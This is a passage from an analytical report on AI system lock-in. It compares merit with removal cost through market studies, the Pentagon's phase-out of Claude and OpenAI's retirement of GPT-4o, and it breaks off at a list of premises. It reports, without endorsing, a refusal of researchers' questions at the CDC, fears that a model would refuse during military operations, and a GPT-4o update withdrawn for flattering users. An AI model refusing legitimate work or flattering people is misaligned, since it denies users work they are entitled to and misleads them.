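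A hospital group could apply Handel's design to its clinics. In the first year it would withdraw the old triage product and make every clinic choose between products A and B, with the group's own staff installing either one. Suppose 60% choose A, and a year later A's supplier raises its fee. If 55% of the existing clinics still use A but only 20% of newly opened ones choose it, the difference measures how much the earlier choice matters. If the existing clinics start to choose like the new ones once B costs $15,000 a year less, inertia is worth about $15,000 a year to A's supplier.

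AI suppliers create something like a forced choice whenever they withdraw a model. When OpenAI shut down GPT-4-32k, Tursio had to choose a replacement, and its choice could have shown what it preferred once it couldn't keep the old model. But moving to another model from the same supplier may be easier than changing suppliers, because the contract, the security approval and some of the software stay the same. In the firm Handel studied, nearly everyone had to move to an unfamiliar plan. For an equally clean comparison in AI, researchers would need a supplier that left the market altogether.

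### The reversal test

When there are no new customers to compare, one can at least check people's reasons for leaving things as they are. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to do this. Someone who thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad should ask whether decreasing it would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they need to explain why the present amount happens to be the right one. For example, someone who opposes longer human lives should say whether shorter ones would be better.

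Bostrom and Ord, quoted on the Alignment Forum's page *reversal test*, argue that only a few of a quantity's possible values are local optima, meaning that any small change would make things worse. It would therefore be a coincidence if the present value were one of them.

Suppose nurses at the hospital double-check 20% of the assistant's suggestions, and the director opposes both 10% and 30%. The director might have a trial showing that 20% works best, or might say that changing the figure would mean rewriting the rota and retraining eighty nurses, which is a removal cost. Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often justify keeping things as they are. Under their test, the director has to state a reason, which someone then has to check.

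The test needs a quantity that can go up or down, so it doesn't apply directly to a choice between two products. For that choice, the hospital can ask whether it would keep the rival if it had the rival now. Suppose the assistant is worth 100,000 dollars a year, the rival is worth 110,000, and removing either one costs 80,000. Over a two-year horizon, the hospital should keep whichever product it already has, because switching would gain it at most 20,000 dollars. If the hospital would keep either product, the difference in their yearly value must be smaller than the removal cost spread over the horizon, which here is 40,000 dollars a year. If it would instead pay to switch from the rival to the assistant, the assistant must be better by more than that amount, and the hospital is keeping it on merit.

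People may not answer such questions accurately. Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked 58 people to imagine running a firm in an old office and say how much more rent they would pay to move to a newer, better-located one. They asked 75 others to imagine being in the new office and say how much lower the rent would have to be for them to move to the old one. The landlord would pay for the move in both cases, so the two groups should have put nearly the same value on the difference between the offices. On a common scale, that value averaged 10.1% of the rent for people who imagined having the old office and 22.4% for those who imagined having the new one. A director who says the hospital would keep its assistant even if removal were free may be showing the same preference for what is already there.

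### Evidence from OpenRouter

Customers of the OpenRouter marketplace can reach hundreds of models through one connection and choose which model handles each request. If this removed every obstacle to switching, their continued use of a model would be strong evidence of its merit. But Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) estimate in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* that OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI traffic, and they think developers and other sophisticated users are probably overrepresented there.

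Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that the leading model usually kept its position for only a few months as customers switched to others. The ten most popular models in December 2025 together had 20% of the market four months earlier, and none of them existed ten months earlier.

Much of this movement may be between versions of the same product. In an earlier analysis, *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found that use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell at once when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, while use of DeepSeek's models, GPT-4o and Llama did not obviously change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash became popular quickly after its release without clearly taking customers from any of the models Fradkin compared it with.

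Fradkin found such lasting demand hard to reconcile with how easy it seemed to switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a programming benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%, yet Claude remained more popular in the weeks after Gemini's release. Programmers may have liked something about Claude that the benchmark did not measure, in which case they kept it on merit. Fradkin also suggests that Claude's brand may have helped, or that programming tools worked better with it.

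The number of models people use is also limited evidence of why they keep a system. Fradkin found that popular programming and chat apps sent requests to many different models, but an app has many users, and each of them might use just one. Borri and colleagues, who have records for individual accounts, report that the average account used more than five models and that 70% used at least two providers. But over a period of years, an account could use five models one after another. Demirer and colleagues found that in a single month, over half of firms used only one model, and most of the others sent more than 90% of their requests to one model. Those other firms seem to have been trying out alternatives, which would help them notice if something better appeared.

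Prices give another reason to doubt that customers simply take the best offer. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same benchmark scores, yet consistently handled less than 30% of the traffic. A 2025 study with a similar finding estimated that moving more work to open models would be worth about $25 billion a year to the global AI economy, and Taboga treats that finding as a sign of switching costs. Closed models may also have been better in ways that benchmarks did not measure. The leading US laboratories' share had fallen greatly by July 2026, which suggests that whatever kept customers with them was not permanent.

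*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student study, estimated how customers responded to prices between August 2025 and February 2026. Prices of individual models hardly changed, so Lisk grouped each supplier's models into tiers. When a tier's average price rose by 1%, its use fell by about 0.78%. Demand moved about 15 times as strongly to other tiers of the same kind (open or proprietary) as to tiers of the other kind. The 15-fold difference held up under several checks, but the 0.78% depended on a guess about the size of the wider market, and a different guess gave 1.10%.

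Such estimates show that many customers don't regard open and proprietary models as interchangeable, but not why. A bank might use only proprietary models because they suit its work better, or because approving an open one would take a year. Market shares also leave out what each customer used before, which Heckman's method needs. The records in Borri and colleagues' study of stock returns could supply this history, because they follow millions of anonymous accounts by day and by model.

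### Is retention a sign of capability?

*State of AI*, the 100-trillion-token study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, goes further than these analyses. It calls groups of early users who stay with a model "the fingerprints of real technical progress", on the theory that the model was the first to solve their problem. It treats the lack of such a group as a sign that a model was not much different from its competitors.

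A model can be hard to leave even when switching to another takes a few seconds. Tursio's prompts worked slightly less well on a newer OpenAI model, and that was enough to break its release process. A developer who has spent months adjusting prompts to Claude 4 Sonnet might have the same trouble, and so keep using it after something better appears. *State of AI* acknowledges that early users come to find a model hard to leave, so their staying isn't a pure measure of its capability.

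Other leftover costs are too brief to explain why about 40% of the early users were still there in the fifth month. The extra charge that Lu and colleagues measured for moving a long history to a new provider falls mainly on the first request, though it might discourage someone from changing models in the middle of a long task.

Adjusted prompts don't fully explain the pattern either. People who started using Claude 4 Sonnet later also had time to adjust their prompts, and they left sooner. Perhaps the early users built more around the model. They may also have been heavier users from the start, who would have stayed longer with any model they chose. That would be one of Heckman's lasting differences. People who started later had also been using the model for less time when its next competitors came out. The study's data did not include what users wrote, so there was no way to check whether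 the early users had a problem that earlier models had failed to solve.

Gemini 2.0 Flash is a difficult case for the study's theory. No group of its users stayed for long, and *State of AI* concludes that people never saw it as a leading model. Yet Fradkin found that it soon had more traffic than any of the models he compared it with. Evidently, a cheap, fast model can serve many people well without keeping the same users. The study also counts anyone who comes back in a later month as retained, even a developer who has moved nearly everything to a rival but still sends Claude an occasional request.

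*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) interprets a similar pattern more cautiously. In its data on open models, DeepSeek's older V3 and R1 models together received more requests than the newer V3.2. The study says this could reflect inertia, but that showing it would require following groups of customers from a new version's release and recording when each one moved. For Claude 4 Sonnet, one could also compare people who only chat with the model and people who have built software around it. If both groups stayed equally long, the software would be an unlikely reason for staying.

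*State of AI* also comes from two companies, OpenRouter and a16z, with a commercial interest in how people read its figures. OpenRouter earns a percentage of what customers spend, and a16z invests in technology companies. The study recommends its retention measure to "builders and investors alike" as possibly the best predictor of a model's lasting advantage. These interests don't make the figures wrong, but they are a reason to want the same analysis from someone who does not sell access to models or invest in the companies that make them.

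### Four practical tests

A single organisation rarely has thousands of customers to study, but it can still test its own system. The hospital can run four tests: a survey, a blind trial, a choice by new staff, and a rehearsed removal. The survey is the cheapest and gives the weakest evidence, and each test after it costs more and gives stronger evidence.

The hospital could survey nurses and managers on how good the assistant is and whether they would keep it if switching were free. However, people tend to rate what they know highly. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 388 chatbot users, recruited mostly through Reddit and professional networks. Those whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than those who had come to it from a competitor. Awan and colleagues attribute this to habit, but those who started elsewhere may also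 have wanted different things from a chatbot, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

Awan and colleagues also found that 82% of respondents used at least two chatbots, and concluded that switching costs were negligible. But trying a second chatbot is much easier than giving up the first. The hospital can learn more by asking nurses about facts, such as when they last used a rival product and which of the assistant's mistakes they have learned to correct. It can at least find out from their answers whether anyone has compared the assistant with a rival, and what staff would have to relearn after a switch.

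The hospital could run a blind trial, in which both products are run on the same 500 past cases and experienced nurses judge the suggestions without knowing which product made them. Better still, it could compare the suggestions with what later happened to the patients. Chatbot Arena, a public website, runs a similar blind comparison by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. As Awan and colleagues point out, the site covers only short exchanges and leaves out price, the interface and reliability over months of use.

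The trial can favour the current assistant in less obvious ways. Nurses may recognise its style, and the past cases may be written in the form it handles best. A fair trial would also let the rival's supplier write the rival's instructions, since the hospital has spent four years adjusting the existing ones to suit the assistant. Even a perfect trial measures only merit, so it can't show what the hospital would do if the assistant got worse.

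The third test, a choice by new staff, is a small version of the comparison at Harvard. The hospital connects both products, lets each newly hired nurse use both for a few weeks, and asks which they want to keep. This covers things a blind trial misses, such as how annoying a product is at the end of a night shift. If most new nurses choose the rival while existing nurses prefer the assistant, the existing nurses' preference is probably partly due to habit.

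New nurses can still be influenced by colleagues who tell them which product to use, and some will have used one of the products in a previous job. They also haven't yet seen the rare, serious mistakes that experienced nurses know about. If eight of twelve new nurses choose the rival, that may be chance, because a split at least that uneven would happen about 39% of the time if they chose by coin toss. The hospital has also already paid part of the removal cost by connecting both products, so the nurses' choices can't show how large that cost was.

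A rehearsed removal is the only one of these tests that measures the removal cost directly. The hospital switches off the assistant in part of the department for a set period and uses the rival, or nurses working alone, instead. It records the extra hours of work, the waiting times and the mistakes. The trial often reveals problems that nobody had listed, such as a weekly report that depends on the assistant's urgency codes.

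A short rehearsal can make the better system look worse. Suppose the assistant puts 7% of patients in the wrong category, while the rival does so with 12% in its first week, 8% in its fourth, and 5% from its eighth week onwards. After one week the rival would look worse, but it is the better system, and its early mistakes are a removal cost. The hospital should continue the rehearsal until the rival's error rate levels off, provided that this is safe for patients. It could keep the assistant running in the background and have a senior nurse compare its suggestions with the rival's.

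Rehearsals can also make removal look too easy. Managers tend to schedule them for quiet weeks and bring in extra staff. The contract is still in force, so there is no termination fee, and nobody has to move the stored data permanently. Nurses who know the assistant will be back next month may put up with problems they would not accept in the long term. But for the same reason, they may not bother to learn the new product properly, which would make removal look harder than it is.

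## Two removals examined: Claude at the US Defense Department and GPT-4o in ChatGPT

A real removal should be more informative than a rehearsal, because staff have less reason to expect the old system back. In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, removed Anthropic's Claude from its systems. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it within days, and removed it again in February 2026. Even in these removals, some of the department's staff expected Claude to return, and ChatGPT's users got GPT-4o back for six months.

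### The dispute over Claude's terms of use

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the basic facts, which both sides accept. Anthropic's policy for military users let them analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the department used the model.

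In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) defends them on the grounds that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The company added that, as far as it knew, neither restriction had ever affected a government mission.

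The department's account puts more weight on its dependence on one supplier. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports podcast remarks by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. After US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Anthropic asked the contractor Palantir whether the operation had used its AI. Anthropic called this a routine question, but Michael took it as a sign that the department could lose access. The department had no other model to use, and he worried that this one might refuse a request during the next operation. In Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he also says Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a wider set of restrictions than the company describes.

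On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that the department had many other vendors. He gave the company three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, which would bar it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Defense Department six months to phase them out.

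Anthropic did not try to make leaving harder. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch from Claude to another supplier if it wanted to. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he promised to keep supplying the models at nominal cost, with help from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition took and the government allowed it.

### What staff said about replacing it

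Before the Defense Department ordered the removal, a senior Pentagon official told Axios that Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The same official said the department would make Anthropic "pay a price" for forcing it to remove Claude.

In March, Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors, many of whom did not want to give Claude up. In the report, which Military Times carried, one IT contractor called Claude "the best" and complained that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Others described the work of replacing Claude. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, relied on prompts and workflows that people had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir would have to put in another model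 and rebuild parts of the software. Developers would lose the agents they had made to search large amounts of data. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that approving a replacement would take 12 to 18 months.

Some staff went back to doing Claude's work by hand, for instance by searching datasets with Microsoft Excel. Others delayed the change. A Pentagon technologist said colleagues were "slow-rolling" it because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline.

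### From the order to the end of use

Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August. A memo of 6 March from the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, allowed 180 days, which moved the deadline to 2 September. A nearly identical memo of 2 April restarted the count, moving the deadline to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) gives these dates and reports that the Air Force did not issue its own one-page order until 21 May. Contractors also had to identify which of their applications used Claude, which can be hard when one company's software depends on another's.

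CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that Davies would consider exemptions only for mission-critical work with "no viable alternative". Claude had until recently been the only model approved for classified use, so alternatives took time to arrive. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said on 17 March that it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran to another model.

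In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Michael estimated that the move was about 90% complete by September and said that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". On 5 October a department official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", and *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a spokesperson told MeriTalk the same. That was 220 days after the order.

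The BBC's sources contradict part of Michael's account. Several people familiar with the matter told the BBC, in a report that MyJoyOnline republished, that the department had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. Several also said that Claude was embedded in Maven. The sources included former officials and contractors, so some may have been describing Maven as it was earlier in the year. Michael may have meant only Maven's main installation, or counted a workload as moved once a second model was available for it. He also had reason to present the transition as a success, and contractors who liked Claude had reason to stress how much the military needed it.

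The disagreement affects how hard Claude appears to have been to remove. If Maven switched from Claude by early summer, the department replaced it in one of its most complicated uses within a few months. If Maven was still using Claude in late September, the replacement took nearly the whole period, and the last tenth of the work may have been the hardest.

The Pentagon may also not have stopped using Claude completely. When CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it was not using it for "sort of war activities", for supply chain activities or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. This is narrower than October's statement and does not rule out other uses, although he may have been speaking loosely.

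The legal position is also unsettled. The department had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, since it has reversed several earlier rulings that favoured the executive.

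### Merit, removal cost and neither

The evidence from the department mixes both reasons for keeping a system with some that are neither.

| Evidence | What it bears on |
|---|---|
| A contractor calls Claude the best and finds Grok inconsistent | Merit, in Claude's favour |
| Michael says Maven's users like newer versions of ChatGPT better and find Grok faster | Merit, against Claude |
| Replacements need certification, Palantir has to rebuild workflows, and developers lose their agents | Removal cost |
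| Staff go slowly because they expect a settlement | Mostly removal cost |
| The Air Force issues its order seven weeks after the department's April memo | Neither |
| The government and Anthropic disagree about terms of use | Disputed |

The statements about merit are weak evidence on both sides. Nobody quoted in these reports describes a blind trial. The contractor who preferred Claude spoke in March, after the military had spent many months learning to use it. Michael spoke in September about newer versions of ChatGPT, and he was responsible for the replacement. Both could have been right when they spoke, because models change quickly.

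Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, which did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their inbox. A fair comparison would put Claude under the same restrictions, and much of the difference might then disappear.

Reuters also quoted an expert who called the military's continued use of Claude after the ban "the clearest signal" of how much it valued the tool. But the military would also have kept using Claude if it had thought the model mediocre but could not replace it in the middle of a war. In March it had no other model ready for that work. Its continued use therefore shows that Claude was better than no AI model, but is little evidence of how Claude compared with ChatGPT or Grok.

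Staff who delayed because they expected a settlement were mainly avoiding the work of switching, since they might have had to rebuild their workflows twice. If switching had taken no effort in either direction, they could have obeyed at once and gone back to Claude after any agreement. Staff who delayed because they liked Claude better and wanted to use it for a few more months were keeping it on merit.

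Terms of use can be part of a system's merit, since a system is worth nothing to its users for a task they may not apply it to. If the department needed AI for autonomous weapons, a model whose terms allowed this would have been better. But OpenAI's contracts with the department also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to the company's statement of principles, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If those limits are as strict as Anthropic's, the department gained little in permitted uses by changing supplier. It may have cared more about who would decide whether a use was allowed. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the other vendors would never hold a veto over the department.

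The appeals court accepted a different argument, also about merit. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges found it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. Part of the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The California ruling describes such an episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version of Claude instead of the government version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result.

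A model that might stop working in the middle of a battle is worth less to an army, but the appeals court only had to decide whether the department's fear of this was reasonable. It did not compare Claude's reliability with that of ChatGPT or Grok, which can also refuse requests. The California court noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque, and concluded that the department wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. The two courts applied different laws, so both rulings could stand.

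Michael's worry about depending on one supplier was a good reason to add other models, but not to remove Claude. He told the podcast that he wanted all of them because he needed redundancy. A department with Claude, ChatGPT and Grok is better protected if one of them fails than a department with only ChatGPT and Grok.

### What the removal shows about irremovability

The department got Claude out of most or all of its systems in about seven months, during a war and despite objections from many of its staff, so Claude was not irremovable in the strongest sense. The removal took much less time than the 12 to 18 months Saunders estimated. His estimate may have been too high, or the department may have shortened its usual procedures, as a president's order could lead it to do. Either way, advance estimates of how hard a system will be to remove deserve some caution, particularly when the people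 making them would rather not remove it.

Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, drew nearly the opposite lesson. She told the BBC that the time it took to remove Claude showed that such systems "are not just plug and play". Seven months is short compared with Saunders's estimate but long compared with the few seconds it takes to choose another model on a marketplace like OpenRouter. Some of that time, including the seven weeks between the department's April memo and the Air Force's order, was administrative delay unrelated to how hard it is to replace a language model.

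Neither reading shows whether the department would have removed Claude after a large fall in merit, which is the test of irremovability. The president and the defence secretary wanted to end the relationship for reasons of their own. The removal shows at most that they thought ending it was worth the burden of switching and any loss of merit. They may have been willing to accept a very large burden, since officials were prepared to go through a painful removal to punish the company.

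Suppose instead that Claude had slowly fallen behind its rivals while Anthropic accepted every term the department wanted. No president would have set a deadline. Staff would have seen occasional mistakes, but replacing Claude would first have required getting another model approved for classified networks, and anyone who preferred to wait could have cited the 12 to 18 months. The department might well have kept a worse system for years. Michael said that, whatever happened with Anthropic, it had been a mistake to rely on a single model that might not have kept up with the best.

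The phase-out has probably made the next removal easier. The department now has models from several companies on its classified networks, and its contractors have had to list where they depended on Claude. If ChatGPT falls behind, an approved alternative should already be running. Having an alternative will help less if Maven's new workflows depend as closely on ChatGPT as the old ones did on Claude.

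### GPT-4o's two removals

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed it for most users. Within hours, thousands of people were protesting online. Many of them posted on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model within days as a "legacy" option (Lai, 2026, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*).

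OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers to its paid Plus and Pro plans had asked for GPT-4o because they needed more time to move work such as brainstorming creative ideas, and because they preferred its conversational style and warmth. The first reason concerns the difficulty of removing the model, while the second is a claim about its merit.

Users who selected GPT-4o after it was restored did not always get it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that from September 2025 ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model, regardless of which model the user had selected. People who valued GPT-4o for emotional support could therefore lose it in the conversations where they most wanted it.

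On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now had better personalities and more ways to customise their tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and existing conversations moved to newer models. Developers could still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but Wu notes that the version matching the one in ChatGPT disappeared from the interface on 17 February. The latest remaining fixed version was from November 2024.

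### What users said they were losing

Lai studied 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and grouped the complaints. About 13% of the posts described dependence on GPT-4o for work, 27% described an emotional attachment to it, and 6.3% described both. One person who used the model as a partner in a creative business said its removal without notice was a huge blow. Others found GPT-5 less creative or disliked its manner, and many objected that OpenAI had taken the choice away from them.

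These percentages describe the protest, not ChatGPT's users in general. The posts came from only 381 accounts, which averaged nearly four posts each, and people who were happy with GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag. Lai adds that people write such posts for an audience and may exaggerate their grief or anger. More than half of the posts fitted none of the study's categories.

Wu's much larger study covers 61,846 original posts by 6,270 authors in 38 languages, from August 2025 to the end of March 2026. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts into categories Wu had defined. It labelled 22,879 of them as containing an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each post could count towards two reasons. The last column of the table applies this report's distinction, which Wu does not use.

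| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason | Merit or removal cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and continuity of the relationship | 36.7% | Could be either |
| Style and quality of its replies | 30.6% | Merit |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% | Neither |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% | Mostly merit |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% | Neither |
| Personal support and shared history | 11.4% | Some of each |

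Many protesters thus thought GPT-4o was better for them, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole movement to switching costs. Others argued that OpenAI had no right to remove the model as it did, and they could make that complaint even if the replacement were better and easy to adopt. The sample again consists of campaigners, who wrote almost ten posts each on average, so the figures can't show how common these views were among GPT-4o users who never posted about it.

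### A test of whether newer models had less empathy

Some of the claims about merit can be tested. Protesters often said that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, compared GPT-4o with two later OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. They wrote 14 scripts, each with ten messages from a user facing a difficulty such as grief, panic attacks or loneliness. They ran each script five times with each model, which produced 210 conversations. An automated tool scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

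| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy could be due to chance (p = 0.115). The newer models were better at recognising that someone was in danger, but also more likely to give advice better left to a professional. In a script about a minor who self-harms, GPT-4o averaged only 3.6 for crisis detection in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. In a script about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for the safety of its advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64. Which model serves a vulnerable user better depends on what that user needs, and someone chatting happily may never notice either difference.

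The study is weaker evidence about what the protesters missed. Keeman and Keeman scored the replies with EmpathyC, their own company's tool, which uses a language model as the judge. The average empathy scores were all close to 9 out of 10, which left little room for a better model to stand out. Finding no statistically significant difference doesn't prove that the models are equally empathetic, although the paper calls them statistically identical.

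The comparison also left out the models that replaced GPT-4o for most of the protesters. It included GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, while Plus and Pro subscribers were comparing GPT-4o with the full GPT-5 and later with GPT-5.2. Keeman and Keeman reached the models through the programming interface, where GPT-4o may have differed from the version in ChatGPT. Their scripted user also had no history with any of the models, so someone who missed a chatbot that remembered their divorce and shared their jokes could accept all of these results and still feel that they had lost something.

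### Attachment as merit or as removal cost

The best argument for counting attachment as merit is that merit depends on users' own purposes. Someone who opens ChatGPT in the evening for company wants to feel close to the model. If they still find GPT-5.2 poorer company a year later, their loss has outlasted the adjustment period, just as the hospital would go on missing a supplier that answered its calls quickly. GPT-4o's style was also a feature of the product, as OpenAI acknowledged when it changed the personality of later models in response to the complaints.

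On the other hand, attachment resembles the investments that economists count as switching costs. A user spends months telling a chatbot about their life and learning how it responds, and would have to start over with another. Wu cites a 12-week study of 25 users of the companion app Replika, in which relationships with the app generally formed gradually. In an equal-start comparison, the user would have spent the same months with GPT-5. If they would have become just as fond of it, their attachment to GPT-4o shows only that they used it first.

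Suppose a user gets 10 points of enjoyment a week from the old model, on a private scale, and would get 11 from the new one after getting used to it. Losing the old model would cause them 60 points of grief over a few months. The new model has more merit, but the user would need 60 weeks to make up the loss, so someone who expects another new model within a year may reasonably want to keep the old one. If the user would only ever get 9 points a week from the new model, the old one has more merit for them, and the grief is a separate removal cost.

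A blind comparison of replies would help separate the two. If people who had never used either model preferred GPT-4o's replies, its style would have merit apart from anyone's history with it. If only long-standing users preferred them, most of its advantage would come from that history.

This would still leave people who value the particular relationship. Lai describes research by Banks on the closure of another companion app, Soulmate. Some users thought they could move their companion elsewhere and tried to recreate it on another service. Others felt that it belonged to the app and grieved as if it had died. For the first group, the loss was largely a removal cost, which exporting their conversations could reduce. For the second, no alternative could provide what they wanted, however good it was and however long they used it. It makes sense to count what they valued in the app as merit,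 as long as nobody treats it as a sign that the product would be better for anyone else.

Users can also become attached to a model because of behaviour that doesn't serve them well. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and it later listed less "emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. A user who would be embarrassed to learn why they liked the model so much may not want their fondness to count as a reason to keep it. But OpenAI can't assume this about everyone who was fond of GPT-4o, and it had its own reasons to retire an old model.

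The distinction affects what a supplier should do. Longer notice, a gradual transition and a way to move conversations to another service reduce removal cost. They don't help someone who finds the new model worse company. That person needs the old model or a better successor. OpenAI eventually offered some of both, keeping GPT-4o available for six more months and letting users set newer models to a friendlier tone.

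### The figure of 0.1%

OpenAI's statement that 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day is weak evidence that hardly anyone still preferred it, mainly because most users could not choose it. OpenAI had brought the model back for paying customers, as Keeman and Keeman note, and most people use ChatGPT without paying. If 5% of users had access to GPT-4o, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could select it.

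Customers who did have access had to look for the model, because ChatGPT opened with a newer one. Defaults strongly affect choices, as they did with Harvard's health plans, and someone with a mild preference for GPT-4o might not have bothered to change the setting. ChatGPT also routed emotional conversations to other models, which gave people another reason to give up on GPT-4o. The figure excludes anyone who had left ChatGPT in August, and because it counts a single day, it can miss someone who used GPT-4o once a week for a particular kind of writing.

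Low use is weak evidence against a system when choosing it takes effort or money, just as long use is weak evidence of merit when a system is hard to leave. A better measure would be the share of people who picked GPT-4o when ChatGPT offered both models and made neither the default.

The figure still has some value. Paying customers who felt strongly had almost six months to select GPT-4o, and the total would have been higher if a large share of them had done so every day. The figure also gives a rough idea of how many people the retirement would disrupt at once. That number can be large, since 0.1% of every 100 million users is 100,000 people.

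### What made each removal possible

Hegseth could remove Claude because he had authority over the people who used it. One official, who considered the change wasteful, told Reuters that staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Other suppliers were also willing to take over. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within days of the order, and xAI soon followed. Anthropic offered to keep Claude running in the meantime, so the military could keep a working system while it carried out the order. The order would have been much harder to carry out if Anthropic had been hostile or the department had had no second supplier.

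OpenAI could remove GPT-4o without anyone's agreement because it ran the model on its own computers. The removal mostly hurt users, through lost working habits and grief, and hurt the company little unless users complained or cancelled their subscriptions. In August 2025, enough users complained that OpenAI reversed its decision within days.

The protest was larger in February 2026, when Wu found more posts than at any other time in the study, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal. By then it had changed the newer models to address some of the complaints, and most people had moved to them. It also gave two weeks' notice. OpenAI could point out that few people still used GPT-4o, although its own choice of default model had contributed to that.

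The department's decision would be easier to reverse than OpenAI's. Anthropic still makes Claude, and some contractors told Reuters they were considering how to remove it so that they could return to it quickly. A court ruling or a settlement could allow them to return. People who want GPT-4o back in ChatGPT depend entirely on OpenAI, because no other company can supply the model.

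## Why keeping systems for their removal cost is said to be a structural risk

Claude and GPT-4o went because someone with the power to remove them wanted them gone. Most systems that fall behind their rivals have no such opponent, and organisations renew them because leaving would cost more than it gains. The argument that this is a structural risk, one that comes from how incentives and institutions fit together, has four premises:

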